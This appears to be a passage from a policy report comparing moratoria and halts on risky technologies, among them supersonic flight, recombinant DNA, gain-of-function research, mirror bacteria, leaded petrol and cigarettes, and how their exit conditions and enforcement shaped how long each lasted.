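The comparison with Concorde is imperfect, because the Boeing plane would have carried about 300 passengers, roughly three times as many, and might have been cheaper per seat. But it would have burned a lot of fuel and reached airlines after the oil price rise of 1973. The project would most likely have failed commercially within a few years anyway, and the safety evidence saved taxpayers money by ending it sooner.

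### From a speed limit to a noise limit

In 1973 the FAA banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over the United States without special permission. FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) explains that the ban was meant to protect people from sonic booms. Researchers had not found an acceptable level of boom, and nobody could reliably control one, so the agency banned the speed that caused it. It also acknowledged that aircraft might one day fly supersonically without a boom reaching the ground.

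On 30 June 2026 the FAA proposed to replace the ban with a limit of 0.11 psf at the surface, less than a tenth of the average boom in the quietest weeks of the Oklahoma City trial. Airliners could meet this limit with a technique called Mach cutoff. Sound travels faster in warm air, and air is usually warmer near the ground, so a shock wave coming down from a plane bends upwards. If the plane is only slightly faster than sound, the wave turns back before it reaches the surface. Boom Supersonic demonstrated the technique in February 2025.

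The technique works only at modest speeds. In a standard atmosphere without wind, sound travels at about 340 metres per second at sea level and 295 at cruising height, so a plane can fly at up to about 1.15 times the local speed of sound (340/295) before its boom reaches the ground. That is roughly a third faster than today's airliners but less than half the speed of the Boeing 2707. The proposed rule would still keep the 2707 from flying at full speed over land.

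A ban tied to one measurable harm loses its justification once somebody can avoid that harm. This is a reasonable way to write a ban, and the FAA said as much in 1973, but it means the other objections raised in 1970 cannot keep the ban in place. A limit on booms does not cover fuel use or exhaust in the stratosphere, and the FAA has left take-off and landing noise to a separate rule. Until that rule exists, the agency does not expect any manufacturer to apply for approval of a new airliner based on the boom rule alone.

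Aero Corner's *The FAA's Supersonic Overland Rule Draws Fire Over Its Sonic-Boom Metric* describes a dispute over whether the rule should limit a boom's pressure or its loudness. Two booms with the same pressure can sound quite different, a point already made in commentary on the Oklahoma City trial after a jet with a particularly sharp boom joined the flights. NASA is testing the X-59, an aircraft whose shape should soften its boom enough that people barely mind it. Under the proposed rule, such a plane could not fly supersonically over land if its boom exceeded 0.11 psf, however gentle it sounded.

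The public could comment until 17 August 2026, and the FAA had not issued a final rule by late August. An executive order had required it to repeal the ban by December 2025, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight*. The House passed a bill in March 2026 that would force the agency to act within a year, and a Senate committee approved its own version in July. AVweb's *FAA Proposes New Rules For Civil Supersonic Flight* reports that the FAA aims to finish both the boom rule and the airport noise rule by mid-2027. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations body for air travel, does not expect to complete its own standard for quieter booms until 2031, and an aircraft designed for the American pressure limit might then have to meet a different one.

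## Pauses with terms for resuming: recombinant DNA and gain-of-function research

The molecular biologists who paused some of their own experiments in 1974 set terms for resuming them, as did the US government when it paused grants for some virus research in 2014. Congress set no such terms when it stopped paying for the Boeing 2707. A moratorium's outcome depends largely on which work has to stop (its scope), who can enforce it, and what has to happen before the work may resume (its exit condition).

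An exit condition can be a date, an event such as the publication of new rules, or a finding, such as evidence that the work is safe. A date arrives even if nobody has learned anything, while a finding may never arrive. If a halt depends on two independent steps, each with a 50% chance of happening within a year, the chance that it ends within the year is 75% if either step is enough and 25% if both are required. The biologists of 1974 joined their two steps with "or", so either was enough, while the US government requires both of its steps before its present suspension of pathogen research can end.

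### What the Berg letter asked for

In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, postponed one of his experiments in joining genes from different organisms because colleagues thought it might be dangerous. In 1973 scientists at a conference asked the National Academy of Sciences to consider the hazards, and the Academy asked Berg to lead a committee.

In July 1974, the committee published its conclusions in a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), asking scientists worldwide to put off two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and the second would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. The committee asked only for caution with a third type, which used other animal DNA. All other work could continue.

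The halt was to last until scientists had better evaluated the hazards "or until adequate methods are developed" for preventing the spread of the new molecules. The letter also asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to consider setting up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting early the next year.

Berg's committee acknowledged that its concern was based on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". It had weaker evidence than Molina and Rowland had published against CFCs a month earlier. The committee also acknowledged that scientists might have to postpone or abandon worthwhile experiments.

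Neither the committee nor the Academy could punish anyone who ignored the letter. Even so, the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium as "universally observed", despite protests from many scientists. It helped that few laboratories could do the work yet and that the letter's 11 signatories included several leaders of the field. Most other researchers in the field depended on public grants and had good reason not to antagonize the bodies that awarded them.

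The pause cost nobody any sales, and it did not stop people from preparing to make money. In November 1974 Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique, which had been invented by Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, both of whom had signed the letter. The application did not break the moratorium, which covered only experiments. The patent eventually earned Stanford and the University of California more than $250 million.

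### Asilomar and the 1976 guidelines

The international meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast. Time's *Doomsday* counts 134 scientists, and the National Library of Medicine counts 150, along with lawyers and others. On the last evening, the lawyers explained that scientists and their universities might have to pay if an experiment made somebody ill. Several participants later recalled that this focused their attention.

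The next morning, participants agreed almost unanimously to replace most of the halt with containment. Experiments suspected of being more dangerous would need stronger barriers, and a few would remain off limits. Nobody at Asilomar had shown that the work was safe, so the first half of the Berg letter's exit condition was still unmet, but scientists resumed because they thought they could meet the second half through containment.

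On 23 June 1976, NIH issued guidelines based on these principles. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from P1, an ordinary laboratory following basic safety practices, to P4, a sealed facility like those used for the deadliest germs. They also set three levels of biological containment, which relied on weakened bacteria that would struggle to survive outside the laboratory. Stronger containment of one kind could partly make up for weaker containment of the other. The guidelines banned six kinds of experiment, including any that released the new organisms into the environment, and generally limited cultures to 10 litres.

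The moratorium lasted seven months if it ended at Asilomar, or 23 if it ended with the guidelines. Between Asilomar and the guidelines, scientists worked under the conference's interim rules.

### The Cambridge city council steps in

On the day NIH issued its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing about a P3 laboratory that Harvard wanted to build. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, objected to scientists deciding what risks his constituents ran. In July the council asked for a three-month halt to all P3 and P4 work in the city, and later extended it.

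The city appointed a review board of eight residents, none of whom worked with recombinant DNA. After months of hearings, the board reported in January 1977 that the research could go ahead under the NIH guidelines with some extra safeguards, and the council wrote this into law in February. This halt also lasted seven months. Its scope was clear, the city could pass a law if Harvard refused to cooperate, and a report from an existing body would end it. Harvard lost little because it had not finished the laboratory.

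Unlike the NIH guidelines, the Cambridge law applied to everyone doing this research in the city, whoever funded it. Companies did not seem to mind, and knowing the local rules at least let them plan their laboratories. Biogen, one of the first biotechnology companies, opened laboratories there in the early 1980s, and Cambridge became one of the industry's largest centres.

### Why companies complied without a law

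The NIH guidelines applied only to institutions that took NIH money. They still do, because following them is a condition of receiving a grant (NIH, 2026). Boyer and the investor Robert Swanson had founded Genentech to make drugs with recombinant DNA in April 1976, two months before the guidelines appeared. Genentech was free to ignore the guidelines, and so was Eli Lilly, the large drug company that agreed in 1978 to develop Genentech's bacterial insulin.

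Both companies said they would follow the guidelines, and they mostly seem to have done so. Drug companies objected to the 10-litre limit and to the risk that rivals would learn their secrets from public reviews. A factory cannot make insulin 10 litres at a time, so Lilly asked NIH for permission to use larger volumes, though no law required it to ask. In 1980 NIH set up a voluntary scheme that let companies submit their plans for confidential review, with no penalties for companies that did not take part.

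Companies had less to lose by following the NIH guidelines than by ignoring them. A company that caused an accident while ignoring the accepted safety standard would have struggled to defend itself in court and given Congress a reason to regulate the whole industry. Companies also needed FDA approval for any drug. NIH had some indirect control because it let universities license patents on recombinant DNA only if the licensees followed the guidelines.

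Genentech could even benefit from the rules. Its partners built the insulin gene chemically instead of taking it from human cells, and the guidelines treated synthetic genes as less risky. A rival team at Harvard had to travel to a P4 laboratory at a British military site in 1978 to work with the human gene. Genentech and its partners announced success that September, and Lilly's insulin went on sale after the FDA approved it in October 1982.

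Congress came close to passing a law to regulate recombinant DNA research. In 1977 a federal committee concluded that existing laws could not cover all private research, and members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills. But universities and scientific societies lobbied hard against the stricter bills, and legislators could not agree on whether a federal law should override local laws like Cambridge's. New evidence also suggested that the standard laboratory strain of bacteria was very unlikely to start an epidemic, and Senator Edward Kennedy stopped pushing his bill that autumn. Legislation also became less urgent because companies were promising to comply without it.

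Britain, by contrast, used its workplace safety law from 1978 to require anyone planning such work, whether at a university or a company, to notify the authorities. Companies continued to work there, so it seems unlikely that a similar American law would have destroyed the industry, as some of its opponents feared it would.

### Loosening the rules

NIH revised the guidelines in December 1978, lowering many containment levels and exempting some experiments. In 1980 it relaxed them again for most work with the standard bacterial strain. At the same time, it added more public members to its advisory committee and required local safety committees to include people with no other connection to the institution.

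Loosening the rules so soon would have been reckless if the hazards had been as large as some scientists feared in 1974. As far as anyone knows, no organism made with recombinant DNA has caused an outbreak. That supports the decision to relax the rules, but it also fits the view that the moratorium was unnecessary. Some participants came to hold that view, including James Watson, who had signed the letter. But they could not have known this in 1974, and they gave up very little by pausing to find out.

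The historian Susan Wright argues that commercial and political pressure did more than evidence to loosen the rules. She points out that the scientists reassured everyone about epidemics, although laboratory workers might face other dangers. The timing partly supports her, because NIH relaxed the rules just as the first products appeared. But the timing fits an explanation based on evidence equally well, since most of the reassuring results came in 1977. Pressure or evidence alone would probably have led to some relaxation.

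### Was the agenda too narrow?

The Scientist's *Reconsidering Asilomar* describes the meeting as contentious and gruelling but generally regarded as a success. One of the two main criticisms is that Berg and the other organisers deliberately left out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes, so the meeting treated the technology as a problem of laboratory safety. The other is that the people who assessed the danger wanted to do the experiments themselves. Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists had been making public policy in private.

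The organisers of the 1975 Asilomar conference could reply that about 150 people had three and a half days, and that they would not have reached agreement if they had tried to cover every issue. Journalists also attended. The critics have the better case about self-regulation at the conference itself, but a weaker one about the years that followed, when NIH held public hearings and Cambridge let eight of its residents decide.

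In February 2025 about 300 people returned to Asilomar for a fiftieth-anniversary meeting. The organizers in effect conceded that the critics had been partly right by including biological weapons and the release of engineered organisms outside the laboratory on the agenda, along with artificial intelligence. The participants also came from a wider range of backgrounds than in 1975. The 1975 meeting had produced one statement that NIH could turn into rules, but the 2025 meeting produced separate appeals that participants could choose to sign. This suggests that a broad agenda makes a binding result less likely.

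In a 2008 essay in *Nature*, Berg advised scientists at public institutions to act early, because it would be too late once company scientists dominated a field. The *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (1975) noted that the techniques had no practical application yet. Those who now call for a pause in AI development are addressing an industry that already has products.

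### A 60-day halt that lasted a year

Gain-of-function research gives organisms new or stronger properties. Much of it is harmless, but work that could make a pathogen more dangerous to people is disputed. In 2011 two teams, one in the Netherlands and one in the United States and Japan, reported that they had made the bird flu virus H5N1 spread between mammals. Thirty-nine flu researchers announced in January 2012 that they would pause such transmission studies for 60 days to give governments and the public time to discuss them.

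The researchers had planned to pause for 60 days, but The Scientist's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research* describes a year-long moratorium, which they ended in January 2013. They told colleagues to resume only in countries whose governments had decided on safety conditions. The United States had not yet done so, and Yandell reports in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that it released new policies for H5N1 and some other pathogens the following month. Replacing the fixed end date with a condition made the halt longer but also more useful, because nobody had written the rules when the 60 days ended.

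Like Berg and his colleagues, the flu researchers stopped voluntarily and kept to their own terms. But this time, many outsiders thought they hadn't answered the most important question, whether anyone should do the experiments at all.

### The funding pause of 2014

In the summer of 2014, US government laboratories had accidents and made discoveries, including possible exposures to anthrax and forgotten vials of smallpox. That October, the White House announced that the government would stop funding new gain-of-function studies of influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. MPR News' *U.S. temporarily halts funding for controversial virus research* (2014) reports that the White House also asked scientists already doing such work to halt it voluntarily. According to Newsday's *White House halts funding for flu virus experiments*, the request covered scientists with and without federal funding.

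*The New York Times* later reported that the pause stopped 21 projects and that NIH exempted 10 of them over the next three years. Five of those exemptions were for work on MERS, which was then killing people in the Middle East. So almost half of the projects either had uses that officials did not want to delay or fell under the pause only because its definition was too broad.

CenterWatch's *U.S. government institutes funding pause on gain-of-function research* reports that NIH promised to observe the pause until the government had finished a review of risks and benefits, with advice from the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity and the National Research Council. The review was supposed to lead to a new policy but had no deadline. NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, three years and two months after it began.

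### One chance in a thousand or one in billions

The case for stopping is that an accident could start a pandemic and kill huge numbers of people with no connection to the research. In a 2014 paper in *mBio*, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity expert Thomas Inglesby estimated that one laboratory working for one year on a dangerous, transmissible flu virus had a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of causing a pandemic. Weighting the possible death toll by that chance, they estimated 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths for each year a laboratory did this work.

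Ron Fouchier, who led the Dutch H5N1 team, replied in the same journal that an accident of this kind at his laboratory should happen less than once in 33 billion years. For ten laboratories over ten years, the estimates by Lipsitch and Inglesby imply a roughly 1% to 10% chance of a pandemic, while Fouchier's implies a chance of about three in a billion.

Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate differs from Fouchier's mostly because they treated safeguards differently. Lipsitch and Inglesby started from past infections in similar laboratories. Fouchier lowered his estimate of the risk for each further precaution his laboratory took, such as vaccinating staff. If five precautions each fail once in a hundred times and the failures are independent, all five fail together once in ten billion times. But a careless or badly run laboratory may neglect several at once, so Fouchier's figure is very probably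 far too low. Past accident rates may be too high for the best laboratories, and they are based on few infections.

Defenders of the research mostly cite its benefits, which nobody has managed to express in comparable units. NIH argued in 2014 that such studies help officials judge which natural viruses could cause a pandemic. The American Society for Microbiology argues that they also help scientists develop treatments and prepare for outbreaks, and ASM (2026) warns that the government's latest policy will weaken the response to future outbreaks. Lipsitch and Inglesby reply that safer experiments can provide much of the same knowledge. If they are right, these experiments are a substitute like those that let spray-can makers give up CFCs so easily, though an incomplete one, because some questions about how a virus could change are hard to answer without changing it.

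During the pause, a consulting firm produced a risk assessment of about 1,000 pages for the government, and in 2016 the biosecurity board concluded that only a small share of gain-of-function research was risky enough to need extra oversight. This narrowed the dispute but did not settle it, since both sides could still hold their 2014 views of the remaining experiments. NIH therefore ended the pause the way Asilomar had ended the recombinant DNA pause, with agreement on a procedure but not on the size of the risk.

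### From review to prohibition

Under the 2017 procedure, a government committee reviewed proposals for research likely to make a potential pandemic pathogen more dangerous before NIH could fund them. The committee reviewed only three projects in its first few years. Because it met in secret, outsiders could not tell whether very little risky research was going on or NIH was referring very few proposals to the committee.

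Concern grew after COVID-19 because some people suspect that the virus came from a laboratory, though others think the evidence points to animals. In May 2024 the White House announced a broader policy, though it was narrower than the first proposal, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). Zimmer and Mueller (2024) report that Lipsitch gave the policy an A minus but was disappointed that the public would get no detailed information about the risky projects.

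That policy never took effect. It was due to start on 6 May 2025, and institutions had prepared for it. But on 5 May President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order also told agencies to end funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in some foreign countries and to suspend the rest until the new policy was ready.

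NIH stopped accepting applications for such work two days later, and in July it suspended more than 40 awards. Treatment Action Group, which campaigns on tuberculosis and HIV, counted at least 22 tuberculosis awards among them and reported that NIH had flagged another 172 awards for possible suspension. Tuberculosis kills many people, but it spreads slowly and antibiotics can usually cure it, so experts do not normally regard it as a likely cause of a sudden pandemic. The 2025 order covered much more research than the 2014 pause because it applied to any pathogen, depending on what an experiment might do to it, rather than to three named kinds of virus.

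The White House missed its September 2025 deadline for a new policy on gain-of-function research. Reason (2025) quotes a critic who saw no practical reason for the delay. The policy is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. The suspended projects had to wait because officials controlled the condition for resuming them and lost nothing by missing the deadline.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal funding for research that could have serious consequences for society and has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes. These include making a pathogen spread more easily, helping it evade vaccines, and recreating an extinct one. Research that only might produce one of these outcomes can be funded if a new independent body confirms that it will not. Researchers must declare in writing whether their proposals fall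 under the policy, and the independent body can audit up to a quarter of those who declare that theirs do not. A researcher or institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

The pause has therefore become a permanent ban for any project that meets the definition. It has no exit condition, except that officials must review the policy at least every four years. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese version of an article from *Science*, reports the argument of Jay Bhattacharya, the director of NIH, that funding agencies will no longer be able to judge their own work. Preventing that addresses a real weakness of the 2017 procedure.

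Critics find the definitions too vague. Lipsitch, who has wanted stricter controls for more than a decade, says that in practice the policy could range "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins, objects that researchers often do experiments because they cannot predict the results. A careful scientist may choose another subject rather than risk a five-year penalty for guessing wrong.

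The suspension will end once agencies have issued guidance and the government has set up the review mechanisms, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The policy gives agencies 120 days to issue the guidance in one passage and 180 in another. The earlier deadline fell on 17 November 2026. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes with entries up to 16 November, still lists the flagged research as paused and tells institutions to keep watching for guidance. So about 40 projects have been on hold for well over a year, though some will probably turn out to be allowed.

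### What private money can still pay for

All of these US rules work through federal money. When the government paused funding in 2014, it could only ask privately funded researchers to stop. In 2022 scientists at Boston University modified the virus that causes COVID-19 without first asking NIH, and the university argued that it had paid for the experiments itself. Karmella Haynes, a member of the biosecurity board, said that year that a policy covering everyone would be ideal but that enforcing one was outside the board's task, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *COVID research transparency* (2022).

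The 2026 policy goes somewhat further, but leaves large gaps:

| Who pays, and where the work happens | What the policy requires |
|---|---|
| Federal funder | No dangerous gain-of-function research; independent review of borderline cases |
| Private funder, at an institution that also receives federal life-science money | The institution must look for such research and report it every year, and is "strongly encouraged" to stop it |
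| Private funder, at a company or institute with no federal money | Nothing, though ignoring the policy may count against a later application for federal funding |

The government admits in a footnote that it would need a new law to stop all such research. The 2025 order had called for a separate strategy on work without federal funding, but the policy promises only that a working group will explore the options. Senator Rand Paul has repeatedly proposed an independent agency to review risky projects, but the Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky 'gain of function' research 'effective immediately'* describes his bills as also covering only projects that seek federal funding. Separate laws require anyone who holds listed pathogens to register, whoever funds the work, but they can miss a new organism that isn't on the list.

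This gap probably matters less for gain-of-function research than it did for recombinant DNA, because Genentech had a product to sell, whereas few companies can earn anything by making a virus more contagious. A funder can enforce a halt well when it is almost the only source of money, but would have trouble halting a technology that investors are eager to pay for.

### Why one pause was short and the others long

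| Halt | What it covered | Who could enforce it | What would end it | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Two types of experiment | Nobody | Better knowledge of the hazards or adequate containment | 7 months, until Asilomar |
| Bird flu, 2012 | Transmission studies of H5N1 | Nobody | First a date, then government decisions on safety | A year |
| US funding pause, 2014 | Some studies of influenza, SARS and MERS | The government, for its own grants | A review and a new policy | 3 years and 2 months |
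| US suspension, 2025 | Seven outcomes, for any pathogen | The government, for its own grants | Agency guidance and a review body | At least 18 months so far |

The voluntary halts were shorter than the government-imposed ones. Scientists who stop their own work want to resume it, so they have every reason to hold the meeting and write the rules. An official loses almost nothing by letting a pause continue, but would take the blame if an experiment he had allowed caused an outbreak. Scientists may therefore resume too early, while officials may put off the decision indefinitely.

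The subject matter also explains part of the difference. Berg's committee worried about organisms that might prove harmful, and experiments soon gave its members some reassurance. With influenza, scientists already knew that the natural virus could kill millions, so no quick experiment could have removed the worry. Even a very diligent funder would probably have needed more than seven months.

The rules that ended the first pause are still in force after 50 years, but in August 2026 NIH proposed replacing them with a policy covering all biological hazards. *Request for Comment* (2026) promises less bureaucracy for low-risk work. The comment period closed in October, and NIH had not announced a decision by mid-November.

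### Mirror bacteria, a halt before the thing exists

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, and living things almost always use the same one. A mirror bacterium would be made entirely of the opposite forms. None exists, but Glickstein (2026) writes in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* that scientists might be able to develop one in the next ten to 30 years. The worry is that immune systems would not recognise it and that the viruses and microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check could not attack it, so it might spread through people, animals and plants with little resistance.

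*Confronting risks of mirror life*, published by 38 scientists in December 2024 (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), called for a broad discussion of these risks and argued that nobody should create mirror bacteria without strong evidence that they would be safe. Kate Adamala, the first author, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave up the project. She is one of the few people in these cases who permanently stopped their own work because of a danger that nobody had yet observed, although she gave up a line of research rather than a source of income.

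Other researchers, funders and policymakers have since signed an appeal in almost the same terms. According to Think Global Health, the appeal is that nobody should create mirror life "unless future research convincingly demonstrates" that it would not pose severe risks. The Berg letter assumed that experiments would resume once scientists had found a way to manage the risks, whereas the halt on mirror life continues by default, and whoever wants to end it has to produce the evidence. The condition does not specify who would have to be convinced, which was also the main flaw in DuPont's 1975 promise to give up CFCs.

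Scientists can investigate whether mirror bacteria would be safe without making them, by studying how immune systems respond to individual mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce. Such molecules may also make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. The scope of the halt is therefore hard to define, because the same research could lead to better medicines and, after many more steps, to a mirror cell. Ireland (2026) reports in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that preventing mirror life is proving harder than one might expect, even though almost everyone agrees that creating it would be a mistake. According to Huxiu, some scientists think it is too early for a ban.

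The US policy of July 2026 bars federal agencies from funding research to create mirror organisms, but Huxiu reports that no government has passed a law against creating them. A privately funded laboratory could therefore still try. The work would be difficult and take many years, and nobody has yet described a product that would need a whole mirror bacterium, so researchers would give up about as little by stopping now as they ever will.

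## Firms that had the evidence and carried on: leaded petrol and cigarettes

Nearly every case so far ended in a halt of some kind, but halts alone cannot show why companies stop. Suppose a historian collects ten halts and finds that the company had a substitute in nine of them. To tell whether substitutes matter, the historian also needs to know how often companies had one and kept selling anyway. Suppose companies kept selling 100 other products despite similar evidence of harm. If they had substitutes for 90 of those, then companies stopped in 9 of the 99 cases with a substitute and 1 of the 11 without one. Both rates are about 9%, so having a substitute made no difference. If they had substitutes for only 10 of the 100, companies would have stopped in 47% of the cases with a substitute and 1% of the cases without one.

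Nobody has a list of those 100 products, and two famous cases can't replace it. But a single company that carried on is enough to refute the claim that some factor always makes companies stop. Leaded petrol is a particularly useful comparison with CFCs because DuPont made both. Moore's *DuPont's Duplicity*, a hostile article, points out that the same chemist, Thomas Midgley of General Motors (GM), had a leading part in inventing both.

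### Deaths that told the company nothing new

An engine knocks when part of the fuel ignites too early, which wastes power. In December 1921 Midgley's laboratory found that a few grams of tetraethyl lead in a gallon of petrol prevented this, at a cost of about a penny. According to *Ethyl* (Kovarik, 2005), Midgley calculated in 1923 that GM could capture a fifth of the petrol market and earn about $36 million a year. Sales began in February 1923. By then, a chemist who had worked on the compound for years had warned GM that it was "a creeping and malicious poison", and Midgley had told the US Public Health Service, which had asked about the danger, that GM had considered it very seriously but had no experimental data.

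The first known victims were the workers who made the additive. Several had already died at GM and DuPont plants by October 1924, when five more died within a week at Standard Oil of New Jersey's refinery in Bayway, New Jersey. Some had hallucinated and become so violent that hospital staff put them in straitjackets. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned sales of leaded petrol.

GM and Standard Oil had just formed the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation to sell the additive. In *The Ethyl Controversy*, Kovarik (1993) quotes a letter from that November by GM's president, Alfred Sloan. Sloan said the partners had learned nothing from the deaths that they did not know four or five months earlier, so "logically" they should change nothing. But "psychologically" their position was very different, so they would stop supplying filling stations with bottles of concentrated fluid to mix into petrol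 by hand. The letter suggests that they changed this practice because of publicity rather than new evidence.

### The pause of 1925

Four more workers died at DuPont's plant in early 1925. In April, Ethyl's board decided to suspend sales until the Public Health Service had finished an inquiry, and the suspension took effect on 5 May. Howell, Chesley and colleagues (1926), in *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health*, call it voluntary, while the Surgeon General's Ad Hoc Committee on Tetraethyl Lead (1959) wrote that Ethyl acted at the Surgeon General's suggestion. Both accounts may be right, since the Surgeon General, who headed the Public Health Service, had no power to order a suspension. At the Surgeon General's conference on 20 May, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson complained that the government had full authority over foods but none over petrol.

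Robert Kehoe, a physician who did research for Ethyl, promised at the conference that if anyone showed an actual danger to the public, distribution of leaded petrol "will be discontinued from that moment". Frank Howard of Standard Oil called the additive an "apparent gift of God" and said that only proof, not fear, should stop it. M. Touart, a New York hospital doctor who had treated poisoned workers, proposed the opposite rule, that Ethyl should keep leaded petrol off the market until someone had conclusively shown it to be safe.

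Alice Hamilton, a Harvard expert on industrial poisons, asked the chemists to find a substitute for lead. She reminded them that in 1917, after about 92 poisonings and 12 deaths, the British government had given up a toxic solvent used on fighter planes, even though it badly needed the planes, because its chemists had found a substitute.

Midgley had claimed in April that science knew of no alternative to tetraethyl lead, but in 1922 he had himself written that alcohol and benzene reduced knocking. Kovarik shows that in late 1924 GM's head of research, Charles Kettering, was excited by an iron compound that looked likely to be cheaper. These alternatives had drawbacks. The iron compound may have fouled spark plugs, and an effective alcohol blend needed 10% to 20% alcohol by volume. The problem for Ethyl was that its rivals could sell some of the alternatives too.

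### Why a few months could not settle it

The Surgeon General appointed a committee of seven experts, who had about seven months to investigate. They compared men who handled or used leaded petrol in Ohio with men who used ordinary petrol. They found damage to some red blood cells but no clear cases of lead poisoning. On 17 January 1926 they reported that there were "no good grounds for prohibiting" leaded petrol, provided that regulations controlled its sale and use.

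Lead builds up in the body, so its effects can take years to appear. Suppose a mechanic retains 0.1 mg a day and falls ill when he has stored 400 mg (both figures are invented). After two years he has stored 73 mg and seems healthy, and he falls ill after 4,000 days, or about 11 years. Merck could have detected the danger of Vioxx sooner by enrolling more patients, but examining more mechanics would not have helped the committee, because none had worked with leaded petrol for long enough.

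There was also very little leaded petrol in use. Ethyl's customers had sold about 300 million gallons in 27 months, or roughly 133 million a year. A doctor at the conference, citing Kettering, said motorists used 15 billion gallons of petrol a year, so the streets had received less than 1% of the lead they would if all petrol contained the additive. Ethyl also gave the committee test results suggesting that most of the lead stayed in the engine. Measurements in the 1960s found far more lead in city air than the committee had expected.

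Writing for the committee, Howell and colleagues warned that wider use of leaded petrol might create very different conditions, and that longer experience might show that even slight storage of lead in the body caused chronic disease. They wrote that the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse". According to Kovarik, it did lapse, and leaded petrol went back on sale in 1926.

Ethyl's pause was real, since the company withdrew its only important product nationwide. It failed because slow lead poisoning would have taken many years to study, and the pause could end long before anyone had that evidence. The committee's rule allowed sales to resume without it, whereas Touart's rule would have kept leaded petrol off the market, just as a lack of evidence kept thalidomide off the American market in 1961.

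Henderson had predicted this in April 1925, warning that the poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be "in nearly universal use before the public and the government awakens" (*The New York Times*, quoted in *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*).

### Forty years of research by one laboratory

Kehoe became Ethyl's medical director and ran a university laboratory that the lead industry funded. So for about 40 years he was a leading judge of whether anyone had met the condition he had set in his promise. He argued that lead in the body was natural and harmless below a threshold, which his laboratory put at 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood for adults.

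This argument's weakness was already visible in 1925. Kehoe had looked for unexposed men in Columbus, Ohio, where he believed nobody had sold leaded petrol, and found lead in their bodies too. David Edsall of Harvard told the conference that something must have gone wrong, because careful studies rarely found lead in people with no known exposure. Kehoe came to treat such levels as normal. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson wrote that the air of the northern hemisphere contained about 1,000 times the natural amount of lead, which meant Kehoe's "normal" people were contaminated. Patterson lost research funding over his stand.

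The US government began to restrict leaded petrol in the 1970s, partly because lead ruins catalytic converters, which carmakers had chosen to meet new limits on exhaust fumes. GM and Standard Oil had sold Ethyl in 1962, so GM no longer owned the company that restrictions would hurt. Bridbord and Hanson (2009), in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*, recall that no federal agency had clear authority before 1970, when President Nixon set up the EPA and Congress passed a strong Clean Air Act. Bridbord and Hanson drafted the EPA's health rule, which the agency issued in December 1973 after a court gave it 30 days to decide.

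Makers of lead additives fought the rule. One manufacturer's lobbyist offered Hanson a job at a much higher salary, and an industry delegation told the head of the EPA that lead was an essential nutrient. Opponents warned that the rule would endanger as many as 50 refineries, but Bridbord and Hanson know of only one that supposedly closed because of it. Between the late 1970s and about 2000, the share of young American children with more than 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood fell by 98%.

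Leaded petrol had largely disappeared from American filling stations by the late 1980s. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021, 96 years after Kehoe's promise.

### Cigarettes

Cigarette makers faced stronger evidence in the early 1950s than DuPont did when it made its promise about CFCs in 1975. Large studies published in 1950 linked smoking to lung cancer. In 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at R. J. Reynolds, reviewed the research for the tobacco company and concluded that the clinical data tended to confirm the link. In 1954 the American Cancer Society reported a 52% higher death rate among smokers.

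In January 1954 the main American manufacturers published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. They said they put people's health above every other business consideration, believed their products were not harmful, and would pay for research. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* reports that John Hill, who ran a public relations firm, had persuaded the companies' chief executives that they could spread more doubt by funding science than by avoiding it.

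That March, George Weissman, a vice-president of Philip Morris, told tobacco distributors that the company "would stop business tomorrow" if it knew it was selling a harmful product. Another Philip Morris executive, James Bowling, made a similar promise in 1972. As with DuPont and CFCs, Philip Morris itself would decide whether the evidence was good enough.

According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, internal documents later showed that the companies had used that freedom to emphasise uncertainty in public while their own research confirmed that smoking was harmful. One executive wrote, "Doubt is our product". In 1998 the four largest companies settled with 52 states and territories, at an estimated cost of $200 billion to $240 billion over 25 years. The next year, Philip Morris acknowledged on its website the overwhelming medical consensus that smoking causes lung cancer.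 That acknowledgement should have met Weissman's condition, but the company kept selling cigarettes.

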